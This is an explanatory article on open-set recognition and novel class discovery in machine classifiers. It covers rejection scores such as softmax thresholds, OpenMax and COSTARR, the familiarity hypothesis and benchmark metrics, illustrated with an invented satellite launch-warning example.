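# Open-set recognition versus novel class discovery in machine classifiers

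## What a classifier does with a class it was never taught

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as images or network traffic, into classes it has learned from labelled examples. Its designers nearly always fix the list of classes before training. Open-set recognition and novel class discovery are two branches of machine learning research that deal with inputs from outside that list. An open-set recognition system only flags such an input as unknown. Novel class discovery sorts a collection of unlabelled inputs into groups, each of which may be a class that nobody has labelled yet.

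Open-set recognition and novel class discovery both drop an assumption that ordinary classifiers make. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) defines this closed-set assumption as the premise that the data contain a fixed set of classes and no others exist. For example, a model trained on cats and dogs works as if only cats and dogs existed. Known classes have labelled examples in the training data, while new classes occur in use but had no labelled examples in training, and there may be any number of them.

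Suppose a satellite detects sources of heat in infrared, and a classifier sorts the detections into four known classes: space launch, known missile type, aircraft and ground fire. The satellite makes 1,000 detections a day. Then a foreign state starts testing a new type of weapon, and from then on 2 of the 1,000 daily detections come from it. These numbers are invented.

Three quantities describe how well such a system performs. The new-class share, written α, is the fraction of inputs that belong to new classes, here 2/1,000 or 0.002. The detection rate is the share of new-class inputs that the system flags as unknown, so if it flags one of the day's two weapon tests, its detection rate that day is 50%. The false alarm rate is the share of known-class inputs, here 998 a day, that it flags as unknown.

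### From an input to a label

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, describe a neural network classifier as two parts in sequence. The first, a feature extractor, turns the input into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the input inside the network. Similar inputs should have embeddings that lie close together. The second part turns the embedding into one raw score per known class, called a logit. A function named softmax then converts the logits z₁ to z_K of the K known classes into probabilities:

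p(class c) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability.

The network might give one of the weapon tests a logit of 5 for known missile type, 2 for space launch, 1 for aircraft and 0.5 for ground fire. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4, 2.7 and 1.6, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 92.7%, 4.6%, 1.7% and 1.0%. The system therefore wrongly reports a known missile type with 93% probability.

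The classifier cannot be right, because softmax makes the probabilities of the four known classes add up to 1. The largest is therefore always at least a quarter, and some known class always comes first. Softmax also ignores the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 4 from each of them, which leaves 1, −2, −3 and −3.5, gives exactly the same probabilities. Low logits for every class might have indicated that the input fits none of them well, but softmax discards that information. The 93% is a conditional probability that the input is the missile, given that it belongs to one of the four known classes. *SmoothOperator*, a recent paper on recognizing closely similar classes, includes that condition in its notation for the probabilities.

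*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) describes a network trained on a standard set of image classes that labelled a photograph of rocks as a baseball, and a fish from outside those classes as a hammerhead shark.

Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Managing the unknown in machine learning* that a closed-set classifier, which must assign every input to a known class, divides the entire embedding space among its known classes. These large regions help when every input belongs to a known class, because an unusual aircraft still falls in the aircraft region. But inputs from a new class must also fall in some region, and they can fall deep inside it, where the classifier's confidence is high. Zhu and colleagues add that training shapes the embedding around the task. Training a network to separate only four classes does little to preserve whatever would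 distinguish a fifth.

The harm depends on which known class the classifier assigns to the input. If it labels the new weapon as a known missile type, an alarm still goes off, though with the wrong description, but if it labels the weapon as ground fire, there may be no alarm.

An obvious remedy is to reject any answer with a low probability. Bendale and Boult found that this helps somewhat, but only a small fraction of inputs from new classes get low probabilities for every known class. They describe the method as "rejecting uncertain predictions, rather than rejecting unknown classes". A detection that the network splits evenly between aircraft and ground fire is uncertain, but it may well belong to one of the two. The weapon test belonged to no known class, yet the network gave its answer a probability of 93%. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) makes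 the same distinction about an older technique, classification with a reject option, which withholds a label when confidence is low but still assumes that every input belongs to some known class.

Another remedy is to add a fifth class called "other" and train the classifier on assorted examples of it. This works for things designers can collect examples of, such as sun glints or gas flares. But as Bendale and Boult point out, the class can't cover every possible unknown object. For example, nobody has recordings of a weapon that has not flown yet.

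In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed label list no longer describes what a large vision-language model, trained on images paired with text, can recognize, because a user can ask it about any concept that fits in a phrase. They tested 37 models on images of unusual concepts. An image counted as recognized if the model's similarity score between the image and the right phrase passed a threshold, set so that at most about 5% of ordinary reference images would match any of the phrases by accident. The best score was 79.8% on the full set and 59.6% on a harder subset; the worst models scored around 1%. The harder subset contains images that one older model matched poorly, which partly explains the lower scores there. The test covers only models that compare an image with a phrase, so it is weak evidence about chat models that write out an answer.

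Even a chat model becomes a closed-set classifier when its user gives it a list of classes to choose from. *Fine-R1* (2026), a paper on telling apart similar kinds of birds and other objects, describes a setup in which the prompt names the candidate classes and the model has to pick one. Without a list, the model can answer freely, but it can't have learned a name for a weapon that nobody has written about.

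### How the tasks differ

Researchers have split the problem into several tasks with similar names. The tasks differ in the data a system learns from, what it assumes about unlabeled inputs, and what it outputs.

| Task | Data to learn from | Assumption about unlabelled inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set classification | Labelled known classes | All belong to known classes | A known class for every input |
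| Open-set recognition | Labelled known classes | Each input met in use may belong to a known or a new class | A known class or "unknown" |
| Novel class discovery | Labelled known classes and a collection of unlabelled inputs | All belong to new classes | Groups that may be new classes |
| Generalized category discovery | Labelled known classes and a collection of unlabelled inputs | Known and new classes are mixed | A known class or a new group for every unlabelled input |
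| Open-world recognition | Labelled known classes, then a stream of inputs with labels added later | New classes keep turning up | A known class or "unknown", from a list of known classes that grows |

An open-set recognition system must classify inputs from known classes correctly and reject the rest. *SmoothOperator* (2026) states the usual rule, in which the system scores how well an input fits the known classes, then outputs the most probable known class if the score reaches a threshold and "unknown" otherwise.

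Geng and colleagues trace the original formal definition of open-set recognition to Scheirer and colleagues. It uses the concept of open space, the region far from all training examples. Open space risk is the share of the space a classifier assigns to known classes that is open space. The aim is to minimize the sum of this risk and the weighted error on the training data. A closed-set classifier has a high open space risk because it assigns all of open space to its known classes.

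But the definition does not specify how to measure "far", or in which space, as Bendale and Boult observe. Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020) add in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* that many modern networks scale their embeddings to a fixed length, so nothing can lie very far from anything else and practically any method can be said to have a bounded open space risk. They consider overlap between the embeddings of new and known classes at least as serious a problem as distance. Overlap seems more relevant to launch warning, since a new missile whose engine burns much like an old one's would have an embedding close to those of known missiles.

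Open-set recognition puts all new classes into a single category. If the satellite picked up two new weapon types instead of one, both would be labelled "unknown". *Category Discovery* (He, Liu and Han, 2025) distinguishes the two fields on this basis, because open-set methods flag new inputs but do not group them.

Novel class discovery groups examples of new classes, but under assumptions that make the task easier. *Novel Class Discovery* (Troisemaine, Lemaire and colleagues, 2023) defines the task so that the labelled and unlabelled collections have no class in common. All the methods it surveys take the number of new classes as given, although some also try to estimate it. Researchers score the result on the new classes alone, so a method's score doesn't fall if it gets worse at recognising the known ones. The method uses the labelled data to learn what counts as a class. Without them,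 it might form clear but useless groups, such as photographs sorted by dominant colour or launch detections sorted by cloud cover.

In *Generalized Category Discovery*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) call the assumption that all unlabelled inputs are new "usually unrealistic", and they define generalized category discovery without it. Their version also does not assume that the number of new classes is known. The assumption that all inputs are new fails in the launch example, where a day's detections consist of 998 from known classes and 2 from the new weapon. Someone has to remove the 998 before novel class discovery can start.

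A rejection step could do that, though imperfectly, and Troisemaine and colleagues mention the two-stage route of rejecting first and grouping afterwards. It will reject some of the 998 by mistake, so the grouping stage will still have to handle a mix of known and new classes. Any weapon test that the classifier mislabels as a known missile will never reach that stage. Troisemaine and colleagues report that researchers tend to prefer methods that handle known and new classes together.

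Open-world recognition repeats rejection, labelling and learning in a cycle. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) formally defines it with three components. An open-set classifier gives unknown inputs the temporary label 0, a labelling process assigns real class labels to the collected inputs, and a learning function adds the new classes to the classifier without retraining it from scratch. Bendale and Boult wrote that all three steps should ideally be automatic, but they assumed that people would do the labelling. Later work has tried to automate that step too. Jafarzadeh and colleagues formalize a version in which the system forms its own groups and learns from them, and Zhu and colleagues likewise place novel class discovery after rejection and before learning. On this view, open-set recognition and novel class discovery are successive stages of one process, and a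 system that has to learn new classes needs both.

Two related fields use much of the same vocabulary. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as one class and flags departures from it. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) consider this largely the same problem as open-set recognition for classifiers.

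### Rejecting an input is different from discarding it

In open-set recognition, rejecting an input means flagging it as unknown instead of giving it a known-class label. Rejection does not discard the input, and someone still has to decide what to do with it.

Troisemaine and colleagues note that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs generally ignore what they reject, because their purpose is to protect accuracy on the known classes. Yang and colleagues observe that people who work on anomaly detection tend to regard a flagged input as an error, a fraud or an attack, while those who work on the closely related problem of novelty detection value it as material to learn from.

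Jafarzadeh and colleagues' system makes this decision explicitly, through a component called the novelty manager. It sends each flagged input either to a buffer, where it waits to be grouped, or to an "ignore set". After the system groups the buffered inputs, the manager checks the quality of each group and accepts it as a discovered class, returns it to the buffer or ignores it. Because detection and dismissal are separate decisions, a system can correctly detect an unknown input and still be wrong about whether to dismiss it.

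For launch warning, the second mistake would be worse. Suppose the classifier flags both weapon tests every day, but the software behind it deletes unknowns as sensor noise. The detection rate is 100%, so the classifier is perfect by the usual measures, yet the operators learn nothing about the weapon. If the software stores the flagged detections instead, it holds 60 recordings after 30 days. A sensor fault could explain one strange reading, but 60 that share the same pattern of heating and cooling are hard to explain as faults, and an analyst can start to work out what they have in common.

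Storing the recording does not help the person on duty when the new weapon is first tested. Yang and colleagues describe passing a rejected input to a human for safe handling, as when a self-driving car returns control to its driver, and a warning system would need to do that as well as keep the recording. An ignore set is still useful, because real sensor faults do occur and a buffer full of them would make the grouping harder. But the system should ignore a detection only if there is some evidence that it is a fault. A failure to match any known class is not enough, because the new weapon would not match one either.

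## How a classifier rejects inputs from unknown classes

A system has to flag an unknown input before storing it or grouping it with others. Methods for flagging differ mainly in how they score an input's fit with the known classes.

### Why classifiers accept inputs far from their training data

In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues traced the problem to the shape of the regions that ordinary classifiers assign to each class. They studied the support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the examples on both sides. Every input on the same side gets the same label, however far it is from the boundary. In their illustration, the boundary runs between dogs and a group of frogs and birds. A raccoon, which was not in the training data, falls on the dogs' side, so the classifier labels it a dog.

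Suppose a simple version of the launch classifier uses one measurement, peak brightness, to separate aircraft from known missiles. In its training data, aircraft have a brightness of 1 to 3 and missiles 6 to 10, so it puts the boundary halfway between 3 and 6, at 4.5. If the sensor can record values up to 100, the classifier will call everything from 4.5 to 100 a missile, although the missiles it was trained on ranged only from 6 to 10.

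Open space risk measures this problem as the share of a class's region that lies far from all training examples. Scheirer and colleagues calculate it inside a large ball around the training data, because a region with a single flat boundary is infinitely large. In the example, 91.5 of the 95.5 units labelled "missile" contain no training examples, a risk of 96%. Their classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary on the far side of the class and adjusts both to balance open space risk against errors on the training data. A second boundary at 11 would cut the risk to 2.5/6.5, or 38%. With more than one measurement, though, the region between two flat boundaries still extends sideways without limit, so some of the problem remains.

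Neural networks have this problem too, because the last layer of a typical network computes each logit as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, which makes the boundaries between classes flat there as well. Confidence tends to grow with distance from these boundaries. In the weapon test from the previous section, logits of 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 gave the known missile type a probability of 92.7%. An embedding twice as long in the same direction would double the logits (ignoring a small constant that networks usually add) and raise the probability to 99.7%. Bendale and Boult point out that nothing in softmax keeps the high-confidence region close to the training data.

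### Thresholds on probabilities and logits

The simplest method rejects an input if its highest softmax probability falls below a threshold. This works with any trained classifier and needs no extra data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes every method in this section that it examines, but still calls this one highly competitive.

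Its main weakness is that softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Suppose the launch classifier gives one detection logits of 10, 6, 5 and 4, and another 4, 0, −1 and −2. The differences between the logits are the same in both cases, so both detections get the same top probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−4) + exp(−5) + exp(−6)) ≈ 0.973

A threshold on the maximum logit can accept one of these detections and reject the other, which no probability threshold can do. For example, a threshold of 7 accepts the detection with a maximum logit of 10 and rejects the one with a maximum of 4.

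*Open-Set Recognition* (2021), by Vaze and colleagues, proposed the maximum logit as a score because earlier work had found that inputs from new classes tend to have shorter embeddings, meaning the numbers in them are smaller overall. These smaller numbers generally produce smaller logits.

The maximum logit also handles ambiguous inputs better than the maximum probability does. A detection with logits of 10, 10, 5 and 4 strongly resembles two known classes, but its top probability is just under 50%, so a strict probability threshold would reject it. A logit threshold would keep it. However, inputs from known classes can also have a low maximum logit. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, note that smaller versions of an object often produce smaller logits. A known missile seen faintly through cloud might well produce logits of 4, 0, −1 and −2.

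It's unclear which score works better. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) found that the maximum logit did better in all five of its tests, while the highest probability did better in 38 of 40 comparisons in the main results of Rabinowitz and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is that Rabinowitz and colleagues also counted whether inputs from known classes got the right label, and a probability threshold removes many inputs that the network would have mislabelled. The assumption that new classes produce short embeddings is also doubtful. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite studies that found shorter embeddings and another that found longer ones, and they see no consistent pattern.

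Training also affects how well a rejection method works. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 rejection methods on 56 networks that shared one architecture but were trained differently. A network's accuracy on the known classes did not reliably predict how well the methods worked on it.

### OpenMax

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced, replaces softmax with a calculation that includes an explicit "unknown" output. It needs some preparation on the training data:

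1. For each known class, take the training examples that the network classifies correctly and average their lists of class scores. This average is the class mean.
2. Measure how far each of those examples lies from the class mean.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a type of curve that statisticians use for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest. For any distance d, the curve gives an estimated probability F(d) that an input so far from the mean is an outlier for that class.

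When a new input arrives, the system takes its highest-scoring classes (ten in the experiments) and finds F(d) for each. It multiplies each class's score by a weight of 1 − r × F(d), where r is close to 1 for the top class and falls to 0 for the last class considered. Whatever the weights remove from the known classes becomes the score for "unknown". Softmax then runs over all the known classes plus "unknown". The system rejects the input if "unknown" comes first, or if the winning probability is below a threshold. (The algorithm as printed has the wrong term in place of F(d), which would penalize inputs close to the mean. The paper's text describes the version given here.)

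In the weapon test, with logits of 5, 2, 1 and 0.5, suppose that F(d) is 0.9 for all four classes and r is 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, respectively. The scores fall to about 1.63, 1.10, 0.78 and 0.5, and "unknown" receives the 4.5 removed from them. After softmax, "unknown" has a probability of 88% and the known missile type 5%, so the system rejects the detection. If the detection had been close to the mean for known missiles, with an F(d) of 0.1 for that class only, the known missile type would have had a probability of 90% and "unknown" 4%.

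The distances cover the scores for all classes because related classes tend to score high together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for great white sharks and whales, but not for baseballs. OpenMax can therefore reject an image that has a high score for one class but the wrong pattern across the others. Many "fooling" images, artificial pictures that a network labels with near certainty although people see nothing in them, are rejected this way. Because F(d) rises with distance, Bendale and Boult could also prove that OpenMax limits open space risk, which a plain probability threshold does not.

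But Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax will probably accept an unfamiliar species of shark, because it produces nearly the same pattern as a familiar one. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit for methods that measure distance to the centre of a cluster or to a typical example of each class. OpenMax also has several settings, which its designers tuned with a sample of images from unknown classes. *GHOST*, a later method that describes each class with a Gaussian distribution, has no such settings. Rabinowitz and colleagues, including Boult, conclude that OpenMax did not do much better in experiments than a good ordinary classifier.

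### Methods that change the training

All the scores above can be added to a finished network, but reciprocal points require a different kind of training. For each known class, the network learns a point in the embedding space that represents everything outside the class, and training pushes the class's examples away from it. The network then assigns an input to the class whose reciprocal point is farthest away, and rejects inputs that are not far from any of them. Dietterich and Guyer describe a version by Chen and colleagues that also generates artificial unknowns near the centre of the space and trains the network to distinguish them from real examples. Dietterich and Guyer think this works because new-class inputs mostly land near the centre, so pulling the known classes outwards helps. They consider it one of the strongest alternatives to the maximum logit. However, Enevoldsen, Gundersen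 and colleagues report in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023), citing work by Vaze and colleagues, that simple scores match or beat it when the underlying classifier is good.

Reconstruction error measures how much an input differs from a network's attempt to rebuild it after compressing it. A network trained only on known classes should rebuild them well and new classes badly. For example, suppose a missile's brightness at four moments is 2, 9, 7 and 3, and the network rebuilds it as 2, 8, 7 and 3. The sum of the squared errors is 1. A new weapon with readings of 2, 9, 2 and 8 might be rebuilt as 2, 8, 6 and 4, an error of 33. An advantage of this method is that rebuilding an input requires details that a classifier could ignore. But a new class may still be easy to rebuild, particularly if it consists of patterns found in the known classes.

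A more general difficulty is that even a perfect model of the known data gives the same score to inputs that are equally unusual among those data. In an example from Li and colleagues, known values are spread around 0 and new values around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 get the same score, yet 2 is about 7 times as likely to occur among the new data as among the known, while −2 is about 400 times as likely to occur among the known data as among the new. Telling them apart requires some assumption about what new classes look like. Li and colleagues also tested a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, and found that its error at this task failed to identify unfamiliar images.

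Training on example outliers supplies such an assumption. The designers collect inputs from outside the known classes and train the network to be maximally unsure about them:

loss = (classification loss on known classes) + λ × (loss for departing from equal probabilities on outliers)

With four known classes, the target for every outlier is 25% each, and λ sets how much the outliers count. In Li and colleagues' experiment, this improved the detection of new classes on most benchmarks, but not on handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outliers used in training. The network also became less accurate on known classes, and its accuracy on altered versions of known-class images fell by over 10%. That would matter for launch warning, where the same missile can look different through haze or from another angle.

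The result seems to depend on how similar the outliers are to the unknown inputs the classifier later receives. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an additional "unseen" class. It correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the unseen class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) found a related problem in detectors tuned on outliers after training. More elaborate detectors scored better on fresh images from the outlier collections used for tuning, but not on an entirely new collection, because they had learned to recognize particular collections instead of novelty in general.

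### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is that the maximum logit works mainly "by detecting the absence of familiar features". A feature here is a number in the embedding that typically becomes large when a certain pattern appears in the input. An object from an unknown class tends to contain fewer of the patterns that the network learned for its known classes, so fewer features become large and every logit stays low, even if no feature responds to what is new about the object.

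The launch classifier might have learned three features for known missiles: a steady burn, a rapid climb and a sharp engine cut-off. Each has a strength of 3 in a typical missile and a weight of 1, so the logit is 9. A new weapon with only the steady burn gets a logit of 3, so a threshold of 7 rejects it. The weapon might also glide and turn in a way that no known missile can, but if no feature responds to these movements, they don't affect the logit.

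Several kinds of evidence support the hypothesis. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Images from the six known classes strongly activated about 10 features on average, compared with about 6 for images from the other four classes.

They then checked whether the missing activity came from the objects or the backgrounds. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including birds, dogs and trains, and held out seven, including cats and buses. They identified the features that respond to the object by blurring it in each known-class image and measuring which features changed. In the new-class image with the lowest maximum logit, features that normally signal the object's presence lowered the logit by 6.2 compared with a typical known image. Features that normally respond to something missing lowered it by 1.1,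 and the other object-related features by 0.2. Across all 857 new-class images, the features that signal presence explained nearly all the variation in the score. The blurring left outlines intact, so the experiment may have missed features that respond to an object's shape.

Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a random new-class input gets a higher unknown score than a random known-class input. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

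They predicted that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding lies from the nearest class mean after allowing for how much each feature usually varies. They reasoned that the logit for a class uses only the features relevant to that class, whereas the Mahalanobis distance uses all of them. The maximum logit did better, scoring 0.88 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10 and leading by wide margins elsewhere. This fits the hypothesis but hardly proves it, since irrelevant features would hurt a distance measure under other explanations too.

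A more distinctive prediction is that covering up a known object should make it look new if the score depends on familiar features. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the objects in known-class images, AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54, barely better than guessing.

Finally, they predicted that training on more labelled classes would help by producing more informative features, even if the system never needs to report those classes. Adding 80 classes to the 10 known ones raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89. This suggests that a warning system might benefit from learning many kinds of rockets and heat sources that its operators don't care about.

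Results in *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) support the same conclusion. A network trained on CIFAR-10 was worse at rejecting outside images that had been shrunk to size than images cropped from larger ones. Shrinking preserves an object's overall structure, which cropping often destroys. Dietterich and Guyer compare the effect to a 1970 experiment in which kittens raised among only vertical or only horizontal lines became almost blind to lines in the other direction.

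If the hypothesis is right, rejection will fail in predictable ways. A new object made of familiar parts will pass as known. For instance, if a state launched a new gliding warhead on an old rocket, the satellite would mostly detect the old rocket's exhaust during the launch. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls it the "familiarity trap" when a network confidently confuses a new class with a similar known one. The classifier can also miss a new object because a familiar one beside it produces a high logit. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each separately. Conversely, the system may reject an ordinary launch because cloud hides part of it.

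People can also manipulate the scores by altering images. Enevoldsen and colleagues confirmed that such changes can make new classes look familiar or known classes look new. They tested one network on one set of images, so the size of the effect may differ in other systems, but a military warning system has to expect opponents to attempt this.

### Information that the logits leave out

The familiarity hypothesis doesn't settle whether the network fails to record what is new about an object or records information that the score doesn't use. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that some useful information often remains. According to their attenuation hypothesis, training the network to separate the known classes gives each class many last-layer weights close to zero, so the logit for that class barely reflects the corresponding features. An unknown input may have unusual values in those features.

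Suppose that known missiles have an average embedding of (3, 2, 0) and that the weights for the missile class are (1, 1, 0). The logit for the average embedding is 5. A new weapon with the embedding (3, 2, 6) also gets a logit of 5 because the third weight is zero, so the difference between them can be detected from the embedding but not from the logit.

The COSTARR method therefore uses the features both before and after the network multiplies them by the weights. It joins the two lists, giving (3, 2, 6, 3, 2, 0) for the new weapon and (3, 2, 0, 3, 2, 0) for the average missile. It measures the angle between these joined lists, converts the angle to a similarity between 0 and 1, and multiplies the similarity by the maximum logit, rescaled to the same range. The average missile has a similarity of 1 to itself, and the new weapon has about 0.82. The new weapon's final score is therefore 18%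 lower than the average missile's, although their logits are equal.

In one example, 40 images from a known class had an average logit of 8.96 for that class, while images from unknown classes that the network confidently put in it averaged 8.14. The average COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.65 and 0.37. COSTARR also beat the other methods in all the main comparisons, though sometimes by less than one percentage point. This is reasonable evidence that logits discard useful information. COSTARR does not help with a new class that differs from the known ones only in ways that no feature records.

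### Do these scores answer the right question?

Li and colleagues think that choosing a different score won't fully solve the problem. Users of a rejection method want to know whether an input comes from a new class. Distances between embeddings only show whether the network represents the input in an unusual way, and low probabilities only show that the network can't clearly match the input to one known label. Inputs from new classes often have these properties, but not always, and inputs from known classes can have them too.

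To show how little a classifier may learn about classes outside its list, Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The embeddings of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.54. To estimate how much of the problem comes from the embeddings, they trained an "oracle", a simple classifier, on labelled embeddings from both the known and the unfamiliar images, which no real rejection method has. Even the oracle made mistakes on difficult image sets, which they call irreducible error. That term seems slightly too strong, since their oracle can only draw flat boundaries and a more flexible one might do better.

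Irrelevant features caused further errors. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best separated the known images from a particular unfamiliar set, detection using the Mahalanobis distance improved by over 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others, so designers can't choose them in advance.

Probabilities can also make known images look unknown. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, contain several objects, so a network rightly spreads probability across several labels. Meanwhile, images of striped textures from outside the 1,000 classes got the same levels of confidence as known images. Across 14 networks, with the threshold set for a false alarm rate of 5%, scores based on logits or probabilities had an average detection rate below 40%.

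The argument about indecision applies less directly to the maximum logit, which can be high when two known classes fit equally well. But the maximum logit also performed badly in this test, and it depends on the same embeddings. Combining it with a distance doesn't reliably help, because both fail when the embeddings overlap. Training several networks and measuring their disagreement doesn't help either. Li and colleagues point out that with enough data from the known classes, the networks would come to agree, even though new classes would still exist.

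A larger network trained on far more varied data has more features that might respond to something new. Li and colleagues agree that this helps and recommend such networks to anyone who uses a classifier to detect new classes, but they found that the improvement is slow. With the largest network they tested, the oracle's error on a difficult set was still above 5%, and the best practical method did considerably worse.

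*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) shows how uneven the benefit can be. It applied a Mahalanobis score to the embeddings of DINOv2, a network pretrained on a huge collection of images. For pictures of colon tissue, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known-class images, the score wrongly accepted only 0.35% of images of unrelated subjects but 100% of images of tissue types missing from the known classes. It also wrongly accepted 65% of new-class images in satellite photographs and 63% in pictures of clothing. A network like this might tell a launch recording from a picture of something else but still fail to recognize that a missile is new.

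In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) responds to Li and colleagues and largely agrees with them. Balachandran mainly argues that some poor results come from faulty tests, which researchers can fix, rather than from the limits Li and colleagues describe. After correcting for this, Balachandran still found a gap across 19 settings between methods that had labelled examples from the new class and methods that didn't. With those examples, a simple classifier could recognize the new class with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, using measurements of how the network responds to small internal changes. No method without labelled examples did as well. So a network may already contain the information needed to recognize a new weapon, but its operators can't make full use of it until someone has labelled some recordings.

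## How open-set benchmarks test rejection

Researchers can't collect test examples of classes that nobody has encountered yet, so they use known classes as substitutes. They hold out some classes from a labelled dataset, train a classifier on the rest and test it on inputs from both groups. Because they have all the labels, they can check every decision the classifier makes.

The designers of the launch classifier could test rejection by training it only on the three classes other than aircraft, then counting how many aircraft it flags as unknown.

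*Open-Set Recognition*, the 2021 paper that proposed the maximum logit, describes the datasets that most researchers used. Three of them, MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), have ten classes each. The classifier trains on six classes, and the other four count as new. In two variants, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, it trains on four CIFAR-10 classes and is then tested with 10 or 50 new classes from a related collection. The hardest dataset, TinyImageNet, has 20 known classes and 180 new ones. Results depend on which classes are held out, so researchers usually average them over five splits.

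### What the scores measure

Most papers report AUROC, which compares each new-class input with each known-class input. Suppose three known-class detections have unknown scores of 1, 2 and 5, and two weapon tests have scores of 3 and 6. The weapon test has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Papers on these benchmarks usually multiply AUROC by 100, so they would report this result as 83, and chance would be 50.

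AUROC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, but an operator has to pick one. *Open Horizons* (2025) shows that two scores with nearly the same AUROC can have different false alarm rates in use. With embeddings from CLIP, a vision-language model, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 87.7 and the energy score, which combines all the logits, had 87.5. When each score's threshold was set to catch 95% of new-class images, the false alarm rate was 52% for the Mahalanobis distance and 38% for the energy score. Rabinowitz and colleagues warn against using AUROC to compare methods, and their main measure is accuracy at a threshold chosen beforehand on separate data.

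Another common measure, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95), fixes one error rate and reports the other. Papers differ on which classes count as positive. *Open Horizons* treats new classes as positive, so its FPR95 is the false alarm rate when the detection rate is 95%. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) treats known classes as positive. Its threshold accepts 95% of known-class inputs, which fixes the false alarm rate at 5%, and its FPR95 is the share of new-class inputs that the system misses.

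Suppose a launch classifier catches half of the weapon tests at a false alarm rate of 5%, and 95% of them at a false alarm rate of 30%. Its FPR95 is 30% under the first convention and 50% under the second. The choice of convention doesn't affect AUROC, but it does affect another popular score, the area under the precision-recall curve. In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025), the highest softmax probability scored 89 on this measure for African animals with known classes as positives, and 97 with new classes as positives.

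None of these measures takes account of whether known-class inputs get the right label. A system that recognizes a missile as something known but labels it an aircraft loses nothing. The open-set classification rate, or OSCR, covers both tasks. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) defines its main ingredient:

correct classification rate = (known-class inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly) / (all known-class inputs)

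Researchers plot the correct classification rate against the share of new-class inputs that the system wrongly accepts, and OSCR is the area under the curve. The rate is highest when the system accepts every input, where it equals ordinary accuracy, so OSCR can't be higher than accuracy. For example, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025), in *SpHOR*, trained a plain bird classifier with an AUROC of 68 and an OSCR of only 43, because it labelled just 53% of known birds correctly. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, complain that many papers give OSCR as a single number without saying how they computed it.

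Researchers also describe how hard a test is by its "openness":

openness = 1 − √(number of known classes / number of all classes in the test)

Openness depends only on the number of classes and doesn't account for how similar they are. TinyImageNet has an openness of 1 − √(20/200), or 68%, and CIFAR+50 has 1 − √(4/54), or 73%. CIFAR+50 is harder by this measure, yet the same kind of plain classifier scores 96.5 on it and only 83.0 on TinyImageNet.

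### The plain classifier catches up

By 2021, specialized methods reported results far above the usual baseline, a plain classifier with a threshold on its highest softmax probability. Vaze and colleagues, in *Open-Set Recognition*, suspected that the baseline lagged only because it had been trained less well. They trained the baseline and two versions of the reciprocal points method on the standard datasets, and found a correlation of 0.95 between a network's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC.

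Standard techniques then improved the baseline: longer training, stronger random alterations of the training images, a better learning-rate schedule and slightly softened labels. On TinyImageNet, these raised its AUROC from 57.7 to 82.7. Switching to the maximum logit brought it to 83.0, so almost the entire gain came from training. On CIFAR-10, training added 22.4 points and the switch added another 3.5. The best reciprocal points method, given similar improvements, was within 0.03 points of the new baseline on average. Much of the apparent progress in the field had therefore come from better-trained classifiers.

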